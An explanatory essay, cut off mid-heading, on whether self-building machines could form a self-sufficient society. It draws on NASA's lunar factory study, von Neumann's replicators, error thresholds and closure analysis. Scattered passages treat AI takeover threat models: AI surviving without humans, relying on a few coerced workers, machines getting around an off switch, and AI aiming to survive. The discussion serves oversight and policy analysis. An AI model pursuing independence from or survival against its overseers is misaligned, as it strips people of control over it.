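# Could self-building intelligent machines sustain a society of their own, and should they be allowed to?

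## What it would mean for machines to sustain a society of their own

A machine society is a population of intelligent machines together with the mines, factories, power plants and computers it runs on. It is self-sufficient if it could survive and keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human disappeared. No such society exists today. People still run the power plants, mend the grid and keep the chip factories going, and without people the computers that AI runs on would soon stop working.

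The idea of self-building machines is older than computers. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines that breed, and after the Second World War the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic by which a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), based on a 1980 summer study, describes a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton package and build more factories out of lunar soil. AI agents now do long stretches of engineering work that only people could do a few years ago, so a factory without people is no longer only an idea for the Moon. The idea also interests researchers who worry about AI takeover, because machines that depend on people cannot get rid of them and survive.

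### A machine, a factory and an economy

Discussions of "self-replicating machines" conflate three things: a machine that copies itself, a factory that copies itself, and an economy whose machines together reproduce the whole economy.

NASA imagined a long row of industrial robots, each complete except for a single fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working as an exact duplicate. The first robot has in some sense reproduced, though a factory had already done nearly all the work of making the second. A robot that assembles another from a kit of parts demonstrates only slightly more ability to reproduce.

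Insisting on a machine that needs nothing at all would be just as unhelpful, since no living thing meets that standard. NASA estimated that the human genome holds about 10¹⁰ bits of information, while an atom-by-atom description of a human body would take roughly 10²⁸ bits. Earth's rich environment makes up the difference. A machine's self-sufficiency should therefore be judged by how raw its inputs are and who provides them.

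The study group proposed to work towards raw inputs in four phases. In the first, a robot arm builds a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and copies its program across. The duplicate must then build another, to prove that it can also reproduce. In the second phase, the arm must also make useful products. In the third, it receives only bars, ingots and sheets, so it must make its own parts, including those for the machines that make parts. In the last, it receives only ores and soil. Each phase after the second adds more machines to the system that copies itself, until that system is a factory. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) identifies the basic difficulty as balancing the system's complexity against its ability to handle the simplest possible inputs.

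A factory that copies itself can still depend heavily on people. NASA pointed out that people could run the lunar factory from Earth by remote control, or even live inside it. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes almost all of its parts from local rock and grows exponentially. But on Mars or Mercury it could not run without a team of astronauts to operate it, and the team would have to grow along with the factory.

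In an economy, no single machine has to copy itself. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, never makes another lithography machine. Other machines do that, and others make those machines. Similarly, cars don't have to make the assembly line that makes them, because other machines can. This answers an old objection the study group recorded, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line.

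*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) gives the idea an exact form. Let M₀ be a set of machines, R₀ a set of resources, and G the function that maps machines and resources to whatever those machines make from them. The set is self-replicating if some R₀ exists for which

G(M₀, R₀) = M₀.

The machines work together to build another set of the same machines. The definition covers sets because several robots may have to cooperate to build one. Living cells also work this way. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014) describes how making one working unit in a bacterium may take several others, and the cell has replicated when it contains at least two of every unit.

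The formula doesn't restrict what R₀ can contain, though. If R₀ includes finished computer chips, a set of machines can satisfy the equation and still depend completely on somebody else's chip factory. The fuse-inserting robots also satisfy it, with dormant robots as the resource. For a self-sufficient society, R₀ may contain only what nature provides, such as ore, water, air and sunlight. On Earth, only something like a whole economy might meet that restriction, so the economy is the unit to judge.

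Industrial economies already reproduce all their own machines, with people involved in the process. NASA reasoned that a fully automated national industry would effectively be a self-replicating system, whether or not anyone had set out to build one. A machine society could therefore develop gradually, as ordinary automation spreads from one workplace to another.

### If everyone died tomorrow

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test of whether machines could sustain a society of their own. She had grown impatient with arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had already arrived, and wanted a milestone that would be harder to weaken. The test applies to a set of AI systems together with their chips, their robots and the industry that produces and powers them. This AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on making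 more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Imagining these deaths serves only to remove all human labour, physical and mental, at once.

A society of machines would need to make repairs almost immediately. The research group AI Impacts argues that data centres depend on a grid with countless parts that can break, and that people make and fit the replacements. The machines themselves would also wear out. AI Impacts estimates that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making them involves one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and much of the knowledge is held in engineers' heads. Machines with a large enough stock of spare chips might run for ten years without people, but they would not be self-sustaining unless they could make more chips when the stock ran out.

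To expand, the AI systems could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, more copies would require more quartz mines, silicon wafers, chips, buildings and power stations. Continued growth would exhaust one source of energy or material after another, and the machines' industry might heat or pollute the places they work in, so they would have to discover new science to keep going. They would also need protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra doubts that the hardware would stay recognisable. She speculates that it might end up as microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, but her definition doesn't depend on this.

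"Indefinitely" is a demanding standard, and no trial could confirm that a society met it. Cotra interprets the word less strictly, to mean that the population could keep living and growing for centuries, until it ran into hard physical limits.

### Why ability is not enough

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had already suggested a close relative of this test. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, a news item about his post, he would call an AI generally intelligent if it could carry on civilization by itself, in a robot body, after all humans had vanished. That is a test of ability alone. Under Cotra's definition the robots must also exist, in sufficient numbers and in the right places. An AI system might know perfectly well how to maintain a power station, but if human crews still do the work on the day they die, it may not manage to build robots before the grid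 fails. (Cotra allows that it might find some clever way out.)

She considers this dependence on deployment a strength of the definition. Once AI can do every job in its own production, she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate, with a delay of at most a couple of years. Anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future rather than about the meaning of a term.

Deployment is also easier to observe than what a model could do in principle, because mines and chip plants without workers are hard to hide. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI trying to outlive humanity could not be confident of running its whole supply chain without trying it first, and that people would notice semiconductor manufacturing much sooner than they would notice a lie. This is only somewhat reassuring, because companies may automate those same plants openly for ordinary commercial reasons.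 Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable the last of those people are.

### Weaker milestones

Full self-sufficiency would come late. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. They also discuss a less extreme case, in which an AI population still needs human bodies but no human expertise. A thousand unskilled people would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to pick up and where to put it.

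Lee accepts that AI direction of this kind could arrive a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he rejects the figure of a thousand people and guesses that tens of millions would be needed. He argues that if the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and that the same goes for work in logging, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra replied that she was assuming millions of robots, with people playing only a marginal role. Neither has a count to support their estimate. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls.

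The number of human workers an AI population needs matters for policy well before it reaches zero. Ten million willing workers can refuse to work, but if the AI population needs only a thousand, a small group of volunteers or coerced people would be enough, and the rest of humanity would have lost most of its power over it. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. A government that waited for AI to become completely self-sufficient could therefore act too late.

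The kind of human help machines receive matters as well as the number of people providing it. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI would need and distinguishes between full human support on site, remote support and no support. This distinction is useful, but the difficulty ratings attached to it are weak evidence because they came from chatbots.

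In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much output a sector would lose if all its people were removed. So far the answer has been 100% in every major sector, even one as mechanized as farming. She defines "adequacy" as the point when the loss first dips below 100%, "parity" as the point when removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people, and "supremacy" as the point when output would rise without the people. Adequacy will be easy to miss, since no one hands a job over to machines that can barely do it. It also falls short of self-sufficiency. Machines that make some chips unaided, but fewer than they wear out, would be adequate but would eventually run out of chips and stop working.

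### Closure, seed and doubling time

Engineers use three quantities to describe a self-replicating system. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that the system can supply itself. The seed is the starting set of machines. The doubling time is how long the system takes to double its stock of machines, so a seed of size S with doubling time d grows to S × 2^(t/d) after time t.

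In round numbers, the lunar design is a 100-ton seed factory that makes 100 tons of its own components a year, so the number of factories doubles every year. If closure is 95% by mass, each copy needs 5 tons of chips and precision bearings from Earth. (Early studies of space manufacturing, which NASA cites, put achievable closure at 90 to 96%.) After ten years there would be 1,024 factories, and the 512 copies built in the tenth year would have taken 2,560 tons of imports. If Earth sent only 5 tons a year, the factories could build just one copy a year between them, whatever their capacity, and there would be eleven after ten years. If Earth sent nothing, there would be only the original factory, which would be wearing out.

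A system with 95% closure still depends on whoever supplies the last few percent, and that supplier sets how fast the system can grow. Designers accept this dependence because the last few percent are so hard to make. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains that electronics and chips require heavy, high-tech equipment, which would take up much of the system's own effort to reproduce.

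A seed sent to the Moon has to be small because someone must launch it. On Earth, the existing industrial economy can serve as the seed, which removes the weight limit but leaves an enormous amount to automate. NASA did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Doubling time determines how long people have to react, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a robot population doubling within months as possible.

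### What would have to be true

For a machine society to keep itself going, all of the following must hold.

1. Machines can make working copies, and copies of copies, without errors piling up.
2. Closure reaches 100%, chips included, with nothing but natural resources coming in from outside.
3. Machines can do the jobs that people still do, including the rare and awkward ones.
4. The system builds machines at least as fast as they wear out.
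5. It can find enough energy and raw material, and get rid of its waste heat.
6. It holds together over many generations. *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* cautions that even a society of self-sustaining machines has no guarantee of lasting.

Answering yes to all six questions would not settle whether people should permit such a society. In 1980, NASA's study group was already asking who would own the offspring of a leased factory, and how simple a machine could be and still get around its own off switch. It reached no firm conclusion on either question. More recently, Yamakawa has observed that people might deliberately keep AI systems dependent to retain some bargaining power, but that this could entrench conflict with any AI that aims to survive. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* recommends, partly for safety, building replicators that need some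 input they cannot make, though an engineer who wants full closure would consider that a defect.

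## Can machines build copies of themselves without decay?

According to an old argument, machines can't build copies of themselves without decay. A machine that builds another must contain a complete plan of it, plus the equipment to carry out the plan, so it must be more complicated than what it builds. If that were always true, each generation would be simpler than the last, and a machine society would decline no matter how much ore and sunlight it had.

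In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, John von Neumann argued that machines can build others as complicated as themselves, though he admitted that a loss of complexity at each step sounds plausible. He pointed out that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. He then described a machine that could do the same.

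### Von Neumann's machine

The machine sits in a reservoir where simple parts float about in large numbers. Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine has three working units:

1. The constructor, A, follows a description of any machine and builds that machine out of the floating parts.
2. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it, much as a device might read a punched tape and punch an identical one.
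3. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has A build the machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

The three units together form a machine, D, which is given a description of D. The constructor builds a second D, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new D. Both machines now consist of D and a description of D, so the new one can do everything the old one could.

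Von Neumann's description can be finite because it covers only D, the machine without its description. If it also had to cover itself, it would need to include a description of the description, and so on forever. It doesn't have to, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. The machine uses the same description twice, first as instructions and then as data to copy. This isn't circular, because D is complete before anyone adds the description, and adding it doesn't change D.

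The old argument fails because the constructor can build things more complicated than itself. The extra complexity comes from the description, which can be as long as necessary. If the description covers D plus some other machine F, the system makes an F along with each copy of itself, so it can do useful work as well as multiply. Living cells turned out to work in a similar way. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA.

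In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) uses the difference between the description and the machine to test whether an object reproduces itself or its surroundings merely copy it. The test is to alter the object and look at its offspring. If the object reproduces itself, the offspring inherit changes to the description but not to the rest of the machine, which is rebuilt from the description. A parent with damage outside its description can therefore have an undamaged child. Neither the constructor nor the copier passes the test alone. A constructor with its own description can build a second constructor, but the second one has no description and can build nothing.

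Von Neumann's argument proves that self-replication involves no contradiction and need not produce simpler machines, but not that anyone can build such a machine out of real materials. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on the subject, notes that his scheme leaves out fuel, energy and self-maintenance, so damage from outside could easily stop the machine. He finished a detailed design for only one version, which runs on a grid of squares rather than in a physical reservoir. A single machine with its tape fills about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

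Von Neumann's biggest assumption is a ready supply of finished parts. He warned that choosing parts that can already do too much defines the problem away. A machine society would have to make its parts from ore, so most of its work would be producing the parts he assumed were already available.

### What people have built

Physical demonstrations make the same assumption, and the parts have usually been much cleverer than his.

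In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made two kinds of wooden block, A and B, that could hook together as A-B or as B-A. He shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, and they collided but never joined. When he added one linked A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that hit it so that they joined as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair likewise produced only B-A pairs. This is true copying of very little information, but nearly all the ingenuity is in the shape of the blocks, which Penrose carved himself.

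The chemist Homer Jacobson demonstrated self-replication with a model railway. Two connected cars of different types stood on a siding while single cars of each type went round the main track. The pair detected the right cars as they passed and switched the points to send them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Each front car already carried the instructions, so the pair didn't have to copy them. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Jacobson acknowledged that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, unlike living things, which are complex assemblies of simple parts.

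*Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) mentions two replicating modular robot prototypes whose builders used LEGO robot kits to keep the complexity down. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), a tetrahedron made of robotic bars dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it had found, and another tetrahedron helped loose bars assemble. These robots could grow and repair themselves only with ready-made bars, and a person operated them in every physical experiment.

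In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced complete copies of two robots, one made of three identical modules and the other of five. Each module has its own battery, controller, two motors and magnets for docking. An operator steered the parent towards spare modules with three commands (forward, left and right) until it had collected enough. The new modules then folded into shape, and a programmed movement pulled the two robots apart. The process worked once for each design. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the offspring could make another copy, which NASA's study group had required even in its easiest phase.

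The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes parts from plastic feedstock, including the plastic parts of another RepRap. But Ellery (2016) points out in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that it can't make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and it can't put a printer together. Ellery regards the motor as the key missing part, since lathes, pumps, drills and vehicles all need motors. One prototype motor with printed plastic parts had too much friction because the printed layers were coarse, and a metal version turned only about once a second.

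The modular robots need ready-made parts to assemble. The RepRap makes some of its own parts but can't assemble them. NASA's lunar factory would have had to make and assemble parts, but it was never built.

### Errors in the description

Suppose a system could do both. It would still have to copy its description again and again, and every copying process makes occasional mistakes.

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out how many mistakes a population can survive. His subject was the first self-copying molecules, but the reasoning applies to any description. Let the description have L symbols, and let u be the chance of an error in each symbol. The chance of a flawless copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Now suppose that the correct version reproduces σ times as fast as the faulty ones. It can hold its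 place only if σ × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means

L < ln σ / u.

This limit is the error threshold. Beyond it, faulty versions appear faster than selection can remove them, and the correct version is lost. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) gives a typical error rate of one in every 100 to 1,000 symbols for molecules that copy themselves without proofreading, which limits the description they can maintain to about 100 to 1,000 symbols.

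A self-replicating factory would need far more than that. Suppose its description has 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) and correct factories reproduce twice as fast as faulty ones.

| Chance of error per bit | Errors per copy | Flawless copies | Longest description that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | practically none | about 690 million bits |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 | 999 in 1,000 | about 690 trillion bits |

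At the higher error rate, the description is more than 1,000 times too long to survive repeated copying, but at the lower rate it could be almost 700 times longer and still survive.

The formula is only a rough guide for machines because it assumes one correct version and treats all others as equally bad. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns that it applies only to this case, and that some patterns of reproductive advantage produce no threshold. In a real factory's description, many wrong bits would do no harm, and a few might stop production. Errors can also occur below the threshold. At 0.001 errors per copy, a line of factories, each copied from the one before, would pick up about one error in 1,000 generations, and only selection would remove the harmful ones.

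Engineers can catch errors before a new factory starts work, so they don't have to wait for selection. The simplest tool is a checksum, a short number calculated from all the bits in a file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the machine copies the file again. A 10¹²-bit file that picked up 1,000 errors with each copy would fail every time, so the machine would divide it into a million blocks with a checksum for each. Even at the higher error rate, only about one block in 1,000 would come out wrong. The machine would recopy those 1,000 blocks, and perhaps one would need a third attempt.

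A checksum helps only if there is a good original to go back to. If every factory copies its parent's file, any error that slips through reaches all the descendants. Factories can avoid this by checking their files against master copies, so that the hundredth generation is no further from the original than the first. The master copies will also deteriorate in storage, so a society would need several of them, in different places, and some way to decide which is right when they differ.

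Von Neumann calculated how well majority voting prevents errors. A machine that makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations would make about 100 errors in a calculation of 10¹² operations, ruining the result. Three such machines that compare answers after each step and accept the majority answer will fail only if two of them err at the same step. The chance of this happening during the calculation is about one in 33 million. Voting would also protect the factory's description. If three copies each had one wrong bit per billion, the majority version of all 10¹² bits would have about a three-in-a-million chance of containing any error.

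The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently, but three machines with the same design fault will give the same wrong answer. Von Neumann noted that appointing a separate machine as inspector doesn't help, because nothing checks the inspector. But a society that keeps a few extra copies can make random errors in its description as rare as it likes. Copying errors would then give natural selection little variation to work on. Edward Moore, who proposed self-replicating "artificial living plants" in 1956, thought such machines should not be able to evolve anyway.

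### Worn tools

Hardware is harder to copy accurately than software. A bit is either 0 or 1, so the copier still reads a slightly faint 1 as a 1 and writes a fresh one, which removes small errors with every copy. But the diameter of a steel shaft can take any value, and it is always a little off. If a worn lathe makes the parts for the next lathe, the new one may start out worse than the old one did.

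The result that offspring don't inherit damage assumes that every part is perfect. The rules of von Neumann's grid guarantee this, but in a factory the parts are only as good as the tools that made them, so damage can pass to the next generation even when the description is flawless. Suppose each generation adds an error of one micrometre to a critical dimension. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 100 generations the dimension will typically be off by about 10 micrometres. If they all go in the same direction, as errors from wear often do, it will be off by 100 micrometres, which is roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper and far more than many bearings can tolerate.

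Machines can avoid this decay by making each part from a drawing rather than copying an older part, then measuring it and rejecting it if it falls outside the permitted range. Each generation starts from the drawing again, so errors within that range don't add up. The parts needn't be perfect. Von Neumann gave the example of an electrical machine designed to work as long as every resistor is within 10% of its intended value, whatever caused the deviation.

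Inspection can only reject bad parts. A machine can restore a corrupted file from any good copy using almost no material or energy, but to replace a worn tool it needs both, plus another tool that is still accurate enough to make the new one. If all the tools of one kind have drifted out of range, a perfect description of them won't help much. Measuring instruments wear too. A laser's wavelength provides a standard of length that doesn't wear, but the laser itself does. Even accurate measurements of a part's dimensions can miss a hidden crack.

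Precision does not have to decline when machines make other machines. The robotics researcher Charles Rosen, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observed that early lathes made parts for better lathes, which made parts for better ones still. Toolmakers can also produce a flat surface without a flat surface to copy. They rub three rough plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots until each plate fits both of the others, which is possible only if all three are flat. Manufacturers have been improving their tools in this way for two centuries, which is much stronger evidence that precision can be maintained than any of the robot demonstrations. But people did the measuring and scraping, and noticed when something was wrong.

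A machine society would have to do its own repairs. At the 1948 lecture, someone asked von Neumann about machines that could service themselves. He replied that injured tissue tends to restore itself, while metal mostly doesn't. He considered this a weakness of the technology of the time, not a limit in principle. Until materials improve, other machines must find the damage, make the new part and fit it, and the society must be able to build those machines too.

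## How much of itself a machine society must be able to make

A society that must build its own repair machines also needs the equipment to make those machines, and the equipment to make that equipment. To replace a worn bearing, it needs a machine that grinds bearings, a furnace that makes the steel and a mine that supplies the ore, and the equipment at every stage contains bearings too. Engineers use closure analysis to find out whether the list of required machines stops growing after a few hundred kinds or expands to include most of the world's industry.

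### How to check for closure

The analysis begins by drawing a boundary around the system. Only natural resources such as ore, water and sunlight may cross it, and the system must make everything else inside. The engineer then lists every part of the system, down to the screws and springs, and works out which machine makes each part, from what material, out of which ore, and using what power. If no machine in the system can make a certain part, the engineer adds one that can, then repeats the process for the new machine's parts.

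The list may never end. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up NASA's lunar factory, explained when it does. Suppose that making each part takes, on average, m further parts that aren't yet on the list. If m is 1 or more, the list grows forever and no finite system is closed. If m is less than 1, a system that starts with N parts ends up with

N × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = N / (1 − m).

The list doubles at m = 0.5 and grows a hundredfold at m = 0.99. Designers can lower m by using the same few parts everywhere, so that a new machine needs little that the system doesn't already make.

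Under NASA's procedure, the system must be able to make every kind of part it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A factory that can make every kind of motor it uses would still fall short if it could make only 500 of the 600 it needs, or if making all 600 took thirty years and motors lasted only ten.

Energy and information need the same checks as matter. For energy closure, the power plant must produce enough energy, in a usable form, to run the factory and build the next one, including its power plant. For information closure, the system must direct all this work itself. A factory that people run by remote control would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts. Storing the plans is easier than directing the work. The study estimated that about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, would describe its entire lunar factory.

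### The 1980 lunar factory

NASA's team chose the factory's 100-ton mass as a trial value. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and it fell within the range of estimates for other systems, which were 15 to 107 tons for partly self-replicating lunar plants and 433 tons for a self-replicating starship. A much smaller factory would have needed a different design, because some equipment was already near its minimum size. For example, the main chemical plant had to weigh at least about a ton to work, and the factory needed two, at 1.25 tons each.

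After landing, robots would spend a working year unpacking the seed. Five would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into slabs for a round floor 120 metres across, and others would put up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and deliver it to the chemical sectors, which would extract the elements. The fabrication sectors would make these into parts, which the assembly sectors would build into machines.

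| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the power |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

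The ranges are wide, and the team's nominal figure for power was 1.7 megawatts. The low total also leaves out the chip plant, which the study lists separately at 3 tons, more than the low estimate for the entire fabrication sector. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, puts the chip plant at 7 tons and perhaps 20 kilowatts.

The number of factories is planned to double every working year, which takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. There would be 1,024 factories 22 calendar years after landing, including the year of unpacking.

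To see whether lunar soil could supply all the materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element this is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract (the team assumed 93%). If an element makes up 1% of the product but only 0.1% of the soil, R is about 11 kilograms. A plant can extract one element after another from the same load of soil, so the scarcest element, relative to need, determines R for the whole factory.

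The amount of soil needed depends heavily on how many elements the machines contain. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler mix of 28 elements would need 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own design, which used only 18, would need 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for 90% closure, so nearly all the digging would be for the last 10%.

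The team planned to process 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product (a little short of the 45), or 4,000 tons a year. At that rate, a factory with 84 elements could make enough of everything, but far too slowly, because digging the soil for one copy would take about 75 years.

Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. The soil processed in a year would yield about 200 kilograms of it, and the acids, ammonia and water on the team's list would use 95% of that. The remaining 10 kilograms would have to cover every leak and spill. If that wasn't enough, the factory could process more soil, look for soil with more hydrogen, copy itself more slowly or import hydrogen from Earth.

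The evidence for parts is weaker than the evidence for materials. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps 1,000 kinds. The seed would need only four of the roughly 300 manufacturing techniques used on Earth to make ordinary parts: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres and cutting with lasers. For the seed to copy itself in a year, a casting robot would have to shape a mould about every 30 seconds. Nobody drew up the full list of parts, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. Instead, the team argued only that the four techniques could make the common types, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. It could not say whether the factory could make and assemble its own lasers.

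NASA's team therefore had no closure figure for the factory as a whole. It concluded that 100% was achievable in principle, but that making 90 to 95% and importing the rest might be cheaper. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) later gave the design's closure as only 80%, and Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, wrote that the old strategy did not attempt full closure. The original study contradicts both, since it budgets materials for 100%. They are right to be cautious about the 100 tons, though, because that figure is a starting assumption and a factory that made all its own parts could be much heavier.

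### The cost of a small gap

Let c be the closure by mass and S the mass of one factory. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ − 1 copies, and together they have needed

(1 − c) × S × (2ⁿ − 1)

of imported parts. For a 100-ton factory, the bill is as follows.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Total after 10 doublings | Total after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 4.2 million tons |
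| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 1 million tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 105,000 tons |

Metzger and colleagues assume that four kilograms must go into low Earth orbit for each kilogram that lands on the Moon, at $10,000 per kilogram launched. At that price, launching the original seed costs $4 billion, and launching the parts for 1,023 copies at 96% closure costs another $164 billion. Cheaper rockets would reduce both figures, but the cost of launching parts would still double each time the number of factories doubled. Raising closure from 96% to 99.9% cuts imports per factory fortyfold, but total imports return to their earlier level after little more than five doublings.

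If a machine society has no outside supplier, the parts it can't make matter a great deal, even if they are a tiny percentage of the total. A robot that lacks only its controller chip may be 99.99% complete by mass, but it won't move. A stock of spare parts would only delay the problem until it ran out.

If each factory contains 4 tons of imported parts that last ten years on average, it needs 0.4 tons a year for repairs alone. A 40-ton reserve would keep one factory going for a century, but 1,024 factories would use it up in about five weeks. A machine society that expands before it can make these parts itself therefore becomes more vulnerable to being cut off from imports, unless its reserves grow just as fast.

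### Starting small

A fully closed seed avoids this problem, but it has to include equipment for making everything, including chips. A seed that relies on imported chips is lighter and simpler, but it incurs the costs described above. Metzger and colleagues calculated that within a few decades, launching the chips alone would become too expensive. They propose a third strategy: landing machines that can't copy themselves and having them build up a complete industry over six generations.

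In Metzger and colleagues' plan for a lunar industry, the initial load weighs only 7.7 tons. It consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people operate from Earth. This equipment builds a second generation of machines from crude alloys, so they have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. Metzger and colleagues compare this second generation to the technology of the 1700s, from which the lunar industry would advance to present-day technology. This should take much less time than it did on Earth, because people already know how everything works and can send the parts that are hard to make until the lunar industry can produce them.

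Electronics are the last parts to be made entirely on the Moon. At first, Earth sends complete electronics boxes. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics, including circuit boards, but still imports the chips. The fourth uses chips from Earth to build dust-free laboratories and lithography machines, so that the fifth can make its own chips. Local production rises to 95%, then 99%, and reaches 100% in the sixth generation. Since no single site has to copy itself, one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon.

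In the model, Earth has to send less if the machines build more slowly. If they build as fast as they can, Earth must send 41 tons in total, and the Moon ends up with about 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, Earth sends only 12 tons, and the Moon ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. Every machine built before the industry is closed needs imports, so staying small until then and growing afterwards reduces the amount Earth must send.

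These totals depend on some generous assumptions. The model has printers working at 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed one generation could need ten years to build the next. If assembly takes the robots three times as long as assumed, the launch mass rises from 41 to 83 tons unless the schedule is extended. More importantly, the model assumes that the share of electronics made locally will rise. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to become as good as people at building lithography machines, but their spreadsheet only calculates what would follow if that happened.

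### Doing without chips

Ellery would rather redesign the machines so that they never need a chip plant. Such a plant costs around $10 billion, uses about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, and needs large stocks of chemicals. Ellery considers this completely infeasible for a self-replicating system on the Moon. The redesigned machines would use as few materials, parts and processes as possible, even if they are old-fashioned.

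Most of the machinery would be iron, which comes from a common lunar mineral. Nickel and cobalt are scarce on the Moon, so the machines would look for them in the remains of metallic asteroids that hit it. Vacuum tubes, which ran the earliest electronic computers, would replace transistors. They are simple and can be durable. Ellery cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. The same technology can turn heat from concentrated sunlight into electricity at an efficiency of 5 to 20%, and motors driving flywheels could store energy for the night. Tubes and motors would give a factory much of what it needs for control, power and movement.

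Ellery's laboratory has built pieces of this system. After the early motors described above, it turned to a conventional electric motor and 3D-printed the steel layers of its core. The printer joined the layers with small struts, which will let unwanted currents flow through the core, and the team still has to wind and assemble the coils separately. The team also built a control circuit of two artificial neurons from simple amplifiers and used it to steer a small robot around obstacles. Ellery had not yet printed such circuits or made vacuum tubes from lunar materials. The system would also need some chemicals from Earth, including sodium and chlorine, and Ellery wants to keep that dependence for safety.

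Vacuum tubes could control pumps and motors, but they couldn't run modern AI. Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, had 2,400 tubes, while a current AI processor has tens of billions of transistors. Even if each tube used only one watt, replacing one processor's transistors with tubes would take tens of gigawatts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) accepts that a self-replicating probe needs a sufficiently capable AI to function. A factory without chips might copy itself under human direction, but a society of intelligent machines needs chips or something equally good at computing.

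The two approaches can be combined. If simple circuits do the routine work, the society needs chips only for thinking, and a smaller chip plant could supply them. The chips also needn't match the best on Earth. Metzger and colleagues expect early lunar chips to be good enough even with fewer transistors in the same area. Such chips would be easier to make, but AI systems running on them would think more slowly or use more energy, so the society would need more power stations.

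### Why chips are the hardest case

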